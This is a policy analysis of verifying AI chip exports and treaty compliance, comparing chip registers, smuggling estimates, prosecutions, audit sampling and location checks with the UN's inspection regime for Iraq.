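A notification system would have to treat rentals differently from sales. Customers can rent chips for an hour, so a form before each transaction would be impractical. Data centers could instead declare every quarter which customers had used more than a set amount of computing power, and where those customers' parent companies were based. The January 2026 rule on exports to China already has a similar requirement. Applicants must list remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

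### Who would receive the reports, and by what authority

Security Council resolution 1051 made reporting compulsory for every UN member. It dealt with one defeated country, and none of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) opposed the mechanism. Any of the five can veto such a resolution. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are unlikely to let the Council impose inspections on their own data centers. The Council could impose a mandate on a smaller state only if no permanent member wanted to protect that state.

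Taiwan is a separate problem because it produces most of the world's AI chips but is not a UN member. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

The Council's later arrangement for Iran was closer to a licensing system. Resolution 2231, adopted in July 2015, endorsed the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme and created a "procurement channel" for nuclear-related goods, including dual-use ones. A government whose company wanted to sell Iran such an item submitted a proposal to the Council, and a commission of the states in the agreement, including Iran, reviewed it and made a recommendation. Iran thus helped run the controls on its own imports, which Iraq never did. If a party to the agreement reported serious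 non-compliance, the earlier sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could not use its veto to block their return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned that September, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the step as invalid. For AI chips, the channel is a useful model of how a state might accept controls as part of a bargain, but it covered one country and a narrow class of goods, and it depended on a political agreement that broke down.

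Another option is a treaty among the states that have the chips. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of earlier arms-control and export-control agreements, suggests that a broad AI agreement could give permanent seats or extra votes to the leading AI countries. This would make it easier for them to join, but the new body would then have the same main difficulty as the Council.

Exporting countries could start without a universal treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining an international AI agency with chip export controls run by the United States and its allies. Countries that wanted chips would have a reason to join the agency and accept its checks. Inspections would come late under the proposal, which cites the IAEA as a precedent. The IAEA agreed its model for comprehensive inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen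 years after its founding.

National reporting needs the least diplomacy, and parts of it already exist. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. If the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, the exporter needs no licence under this provision but must report the transaction. This report is the nearest current equivalent of an Iraqi notification, although only the seller's side files it, and it goes to one government.

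An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had a similar element. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, buyers in 18 favoured destinations had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips on or rent them out elsewhere. For shipments above 253 million TPP, the exporter had to send this certificate to the US government in advance. A government can introduce national reporting quickly, but a new administration can abandon it just as quickly. The US government never enforced this rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

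In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They group the checks by whether they cover where chips are, who has access to them or what users do with them, and consider whether the bureau, exporters or accredited auditors should do the checking. They expect the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

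### Proposals for registers and declarations

Chip registers are now a standard part of proposals for international AI agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include a register of chip locations. Six would also track production, and five would require reports on how much computing power users consume. The proposals by Harack and colleagues (2025) and Baker and colleagues (2025) include a location register, production tracking, and inspections of data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite earlier work by Shavit (2023) for tracking new chips from the factory and for rerunning a developer's declared computations to check the declaration.

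The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules among these sources. Its purpose is far more ambitious than export control. It would stop the development of AI that greatly surpasses humans until developers could build it safely. All clusters larger than 16 H100s would have to be in declared facilities. Each country would register the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in them within 120 days of the treaty taking effect.

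| | Iraqi mechanism, 1996 | Draft treaty, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports a cross-border transfer | Iraq and the supplier's government | The sending and receiving countries |
| Notice | Before shipment, and at least 60 days for biological imports | At least 14 days |
| Permission | Not needed for dual-use goods under the mechanism itself | Needed for every transfer, with approval presumed between member countries |
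| Regular declarations | Every six months | Every 90 days |
| Who sees the reports | UNSCOM and the IAEA | The treaty's technical body, the United States and China |
| Inspection of a suspected undeclared site | Anywhere in Iraq, without notice | Only if the United States and China both agree, with access within 24 hours |

The draft would also keep broken or surplus chips on the register until officials had certified their destruction. Without this requirement, an owner could write off working chips as scrap and sell them, and this gap would grow with time. The engines for Iraq's missiles came out of Polish scrapyards in much the same way.

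The rule on suspected sites is a serious weakness. The treaty's governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could order a challenge inspection only by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by placing inspectors permanently in declared data centers and allowing both countries to use their own intelligence services, but challenge inspections are most needed for hidden data centers.

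Scher and colleagues cite Iraq's obstruction of UNSCOM's inspectors, and the bombing that followed in 1998, as a precedent for using force against a state that breaks the rules. Their precedents for registering chips and controlling transfers are the 1922 naval treaty, nuclear arms treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention, IAEA safeguards and various export controls. They do not include Resolution 1051, although their draft, like the resolution, has both the sending and the receiving country report the same shipment.

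### Secrecy, cost and sovereignty

A competitor could use a register of AI chips to learn how much computing power a company had and when it planned to expand. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) cites a historian of the IAEA who found that states had a similar fear that inspectors might conduct industrial espionage. It also notes that Japan pressed for especially strict rules against disclosure.

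To protect commercial secrets, the Joint Unit let only UNSCOM and the IAEA see the forms. The draft treaty protects such secrets in general terms, but its technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. A French or Indian cloud company would thus be giving its plans to the home governments of its main competitors. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think neither power would trust a body that could withhold information. A more limited system could keep serial numbers and customers' names with the receiving office and give governments only totals and unexplained discrepancies.

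Locations are also sensitive because the draft permits sabotage or military attack, as a last resort, against a country that is developing forbidden AI. It favours concentrating chips partly because that makes them easier to disable. A country that filed an honest register would therefore be supplying a list of targets. Scher and colleagues reply that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centers are. That is a fair answer for the largest sites, but the register would reveal much more about smaller ones.

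The paperwork looks manageable. The world has 20.2 million leading AI chips, and the Joint Unit handled only roughly 185 transactions, but one form with an attached list could cover all 800 chips in the Malaysian order, and a computer could match the serial numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that its standard licence application takes 29.7 minutes. Checking the reports would take much more work, because people would have to visit data centers and question owners about discrepancies. UNSCOM was short of staff even for its few transactions.

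Inspections also interrupt work. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the US military complained about such interruptions before the New START nuclear treaty, so American negotiators sought simpler inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests lighter inspections for data centers, in which inspectors would examine only randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring equipment. A small sample can reveal widespread tampering in a large data center, but it is less likely to reveal that a few chips are missing.

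Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer, because Iraq accepted foreign inspectors only after losing a war and while under an embargo. A country with its own chip industry would have to agree freely. *Governing dual-use technologies* predicts that governments will tolerate intrusive checks more readily if they see the danger as serious, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. In the meantime, access to chips is the main incentive exporters can offer. It should work best on countries that depend on imports and least well on China, which is building its own supply chain.

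A government could also agree to a register and then resist checks on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that ownership records risk becoming symbolic without routine and credible verification, and calls for third-party audits and surprise inspections to find hidden or diverted chips. Iraq's half-yearly declarations support this warning, because inspectors discovered many omissions only by visiting the sites.

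## Finding AI chips that nobody reported

A chip register would begin with what companies declared, which would leave out smuggled chips. Smugglers have already taken large numbers of AI chips into China without the licences that the United States has required for the most advanced models since October 2022. These chips resemble the foreign goods that Iraq bought outside the import mechanism. Researchers have tried to estimate how many smuggled chips there are, though nobody made such an estimate for Iraq's goods.

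### How many chips smugglers have moved

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand (CNAS 2023). For 2024, it estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). It extrapolated the 2024 estimate from known cases, multiplying the likely number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

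Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the newest estimate, puts all smuggling up to the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Many of the later chips were faster than an H100, so the median number of physical chips is lower, at 466,000.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates, with more weight on the first. The first started from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations alleged had been diverted from the legal supply chain. Epoch AI lowered this number because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate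 fraud. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate started from sellers inside China, following the CNAS method, and gave about 700,000.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 | 2023 | None given | Hundreds to low thousands of chips |
| CNAS, 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents |

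An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years. The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. All of them depend on a detection rate that nobody can measure, just as nobody knew what share of Iraq's unreported purchases the inspectors noticed.

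Even the low end is a lot of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total supply, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate would be almost a quarter of that.

### Two prosecutions

In the first case, Operation Gatekeeper, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's December 2025 press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Wire transfers from China provided more than $50 million to pay for them.

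Prosecutors also charged two other men, neither of whom had been convicted according to the release. Prosecutors allege that intermediaries bought chips by claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and the export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. A notification system would have received little useful information, because a sale to an American customer is not an export and the later shipment did not appear to contain chips.

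The second case is much larger. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against a co-founder of an American server maker, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. Epoch AI identifies the company as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that a firm in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user, that a logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, and that brokers sent many of them on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025. The defendants are presumed innocent.

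The false end user served the same purpose as the front organisations and end-user certificates that Iraq relied on in the 1980s. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice accused three people of naming Thai companies as the buyers of servers bound for China.

The Justice Department did not disclose what first exposed either of the two larger schemes. It named the agencies that investigated, and in the first case it said authorities had detained a shipment. In the second case, according to Epoch AI, the Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on deliveries to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the allegations became public. We therefore can't tell from the published record whether the first clue came from export paperwork, a tip or surveillance.

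Customs officers made some of the other discoveries. In June 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth about 17 million Singapore dollars. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reported that the shippers had declared them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit destination. That October, Malaysia intercepted another $12.2 million worth of servers declared as "electric components", according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country since July 2025, which gave officers grounds to act in both cases. Both shipments were worth a tiny fraction of the $2.5 billion in the March indictment.

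### The chips missing from Megaspeed's data centers

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the best example so far of investigators finding a discrepancy by comparing imports with an inventory. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves 50,000 chips, or 37 per cent of the imports, unexplained.

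The method is a material balance for a single customer, which UNSCOM would have recognised. As with UNSCOM's balances, a shortfall does not prove diversion. The missing chips could have been in storage or on their way to a building, and Epoch AI's model included the possibility that nobody had diverted any of them.

US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed then imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg finding relayed in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). A chip maker can stop selling to a customer and still lose track of the chips that customer buys from others. A register of every resale would have shown the later purchases if the resellers had filed honestly.

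On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive (CBS News, *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China*, 2026). They allege that he conspired to divert Nvidia servers to China while working on Megaspeed's behalf (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026).

This indictment may mean that the smuggling estimates count some chips twice. Verilumia's *U.S. indictment alleges $2.5 billion Nvidia diversion to China* (2026) reports that the indictment also names two of the three defendants from the March case and again values the equipment at about $2.5 billion. Epoch AI had treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate, and together they make up 252,000 of its 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents. If both cases involve the same chips, removing Megaspeed's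 share would cut the alleged total to about 171,000. The chips may still be different, because Epoch AI understood that Megaspeed had bought from Nvidia and another server maker.

### When one country's trade figures don't match another's

The Joint Unit compared Iraq's forms with those of its suppliers. Investigators could make a similar comparison for chips without a new reporting system, because customs services already record both exports and imports. Juniewicz did this for Epoch AI in September 2026 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

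In Iraq the buyer had more reason to hide a purchase, but in this case China recorded the chips and the exporting country did not. This is probably because exporting the chips breaks American rules but selling them inside China is legal, so an importer has less reason to disguise them on arrival.

The $3.2 billion gap does not measure smuggling, because countries' trade figures often disagree for ordinary reasons. For example, goods may pass through a port without counting as its exports, or countries may use different codes for the same machine. The figures also cover all servers, not just AI servers. The comparison is most useful for choosing where to look, and China could prevent it by no longer publishing the figures.

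Investigators can find other leads in records of this kind. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments across Southeast Asia, and mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth.

### What inspectors could learn from serial numbers

An inspector could find a server in a data center for every entry in the register and still be counting fakes. In the March indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas in rented warehouses after the real servers had left for China. The server maker's own auditors visited in August 2025. Later, before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, members of the group allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas, and a security camera filmed them.

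A sticker therefore proves very little. Inspectors need to switch the server on, read each chip's identity electronically, and run a calculation on each chip. An empty case would fail this test, so passing it is better evidence than any of UNSCOM's tags.

A register would also be more useful if fewer companies handled the chips between the factory and the buyer. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes that the US government certify distributors and require the use of approved logistics companies, with tags at the point of sale and digital shipping documents. Those companies would report to the Bureau of Industry and Security. This would make it harder to repack servers in transit, but it would not help once a certified distributor had delivered them to a buyer who lied.

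Visits require staff, and the bureau has fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million to enforce controls on all American dual-use exports, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. The servers in the March indictment were worth more than twelve times that budget.

### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Fortunately, inspectors do not have to look at every chip in a building. Take a site that declares 100,000 chips of which 1,000, or 1 per cent, are missing. The inspector draws serial numbers at random from the declaration and asks the operator to produce each chip. Every draw has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the probability that 300 draws find at least one gap is:

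1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of checks depends mainly on the share that is missing. For a site of 100,000 chips, the approximate figures are:

| Chips missing | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |

Random checks are therefore good at finding large thefts but poor at finding small ones. A smuggler who took ten chips from each of a hundred sites would still get 1,000 chips but would be much harder to catch.

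The draws must also be independent. Chips usually come eight to a server, and a thief is likely to take the whole machine. An inspector who saved time by opening 38 servers and checking every chip in each would still check 304 chips, but the chance of finding a gap would fall to about 32 per cent. To keep that chance at 95 per cent, the inspector would have to visit 300 different servers.

The timing of an audit also matters, because an operator who knows the date can borrow chips from another site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, raises this objection to the American bill, which mentions only "periodic" audits, and points out that nuclear inspectors rely on surprise. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but this objection doesn't require legal expertise.

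An inspector checking serial numbers at a declared site cannot find chips in a second building that the operator never declared, whether the inspector checks 300 serial numbers or all 100,000.

### How a timing signal limits where a chip can be

Location verification would let officials check chips between visits. The basic method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange takes.

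In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Even if the owner sent the signal through the air at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be in China.

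The owner cannot pass this test by forwarding the message to a chip in China, because the extra distance adds time. Congested networks and slow processing also add time, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. A slow answer is therefore inconclusive, although a quick one still proves that the chip is near. If the Kuala Lumpur chip took 40 milliseconds to answer, it could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometres of the landmark, an area that includes much of China. Officials would then need a landmark closer to the data center or a better connection.

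The result is also only a rough location. A response time of ten milliseconds rules out China but leaves Thailand, Singapore and much of Vietnam. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, but ordinary network delays make it unrealistic to tell one building from the next. That may be precise enough for export control, since officials mainly want to know whether the chip is still in a permitted country. They would still need to visit data centers to check compliance with a treaty that limits each one.

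The method can fail if an owner extracts the chip's secret key, leaves the key on a computer in Malaysia and takes the chip to China, so the chip must protect its key well. It can also fail if the owner simply disconnects the chip. Officials would have to treat a missing response as a reason to visit, while allowing for chips that had broken down or lost their connection. Chips that smugglers moved before the system began would never have responded.

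Bill Foster, a US congressman and former physicist, says much of the technology for location checks is already in Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that independent experts agreed with him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for these checks, points to working prototypes on the H100. The prototypes show that the method can work on real chips, but not how many false alarms it would raise across millions of them.

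### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to the text Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country.

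On-site audits would also qualify, although the name suggests electronics. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, companies' own statements, and location signals as options. If Commerce accepted company statements alone, it would have little more evidence than UNSCOM had from Iraq's declarations before anyone checked them.

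The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account.

By early December 2026 the act was not yet law. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December.

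### How 100,000 chips could vanish in the count

A material balance can show that chips are missing even when nobody knows where they are, but errors in the totals weaken it. Suppose manufacturers made 5 million chips, give or take 2 per cent, and inspectors can account for 4.9 million. The missing 100,000 could be in a secret data center, or the production count could be too high by that amount.

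The 2 per cent figure is probably pessimistic for a compulsory register, because officials would be counting serial numbers and most errors would come from scrapped, replaced or dismantled chips. Serial numbers let UNSCOM account for nearly all of Iraq's imported missiles.

Public estimates are much rougher. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group calculates Nvidia's production from its revenue and estimated prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 7 million chips of two recent generations by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group corrected an error that had inflated its total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. The error was larger than the group's median estimate of all smuggling to China.

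Balances for individual companies are more promising. A 2 per cent error in the count of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips would be about 2,700 chips, far too few to explain a gap of 50,000.

### Could anyone see the missing chips?

A hundred thousand chips would draw 100 megawatts at 1,000 watts each, the figure used earlier for the Malaysian order. Nvidia rates its newer B300 at up to 1,400 watts, so the same number of B300s would draw up to 140 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling.

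A single site of that size would be hard to hide. It would need a high-voltage connection, rows of transformers and a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. Satellites could photograph the construction, and the electricity company would know about the demand. Outside analysts already study such sites. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center.

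But the owner could divide the chips among 100 buildings, with 1,000 in each. The chips in each building would draw 1 to 1.5 megawatts, which is normal for a factory or a hospital. Chips divided this way would suit many small jobs better than one very large training run, as with rentals split between data centers.

The chips could also go into a known data center. A satellite image can show the cooling plant, but not whether the servers contain smuggled Nvidia chips or legal ones from Huawei. This matters most in China, which has many large data centers. At 1,000 watts each, the 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would draw roughly 470 megawatts, but the evidence for that estimate came from indictments and journalists, not from satellites or power records.

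### Are chips easier to track than Iraq's imports?

Up to the first sale, AI chips are easier to track than the equipment UNSCOM monitored in Iraq, because production is so concentrated and every chip has a serial number. A chip can also respond to a location check, and UNSCOM had no comparable way to locate a fermenter. A large group of chips also uses enough power to be noticeable.

The advantages shrink after the first sale. The servers in the March indictment cost roughly $31,000 per chip, so a few pallets can hold millions of dollars' worth of them. The profits are also large. In one case that Epoch AI lists, chips bought for about $50 million sold for $103 million. Each resale gives a dishonest owner another chance to drop off the register, and if buyer and seller collude, neither will report the sale.

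The greatest difference is that Iraq had a legal duty to report its imports and to let inspectors search for any it had not reported, while China has accepted neither duty for AI chips. American officials can therefore look for a missing chip in Malaysia, with Malaysia's help, but cannot search for it in a Chinese data center.

Location checks also cannot show who is renting a chip. Malaysia does not require its data centers to disclose their end users, and people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).
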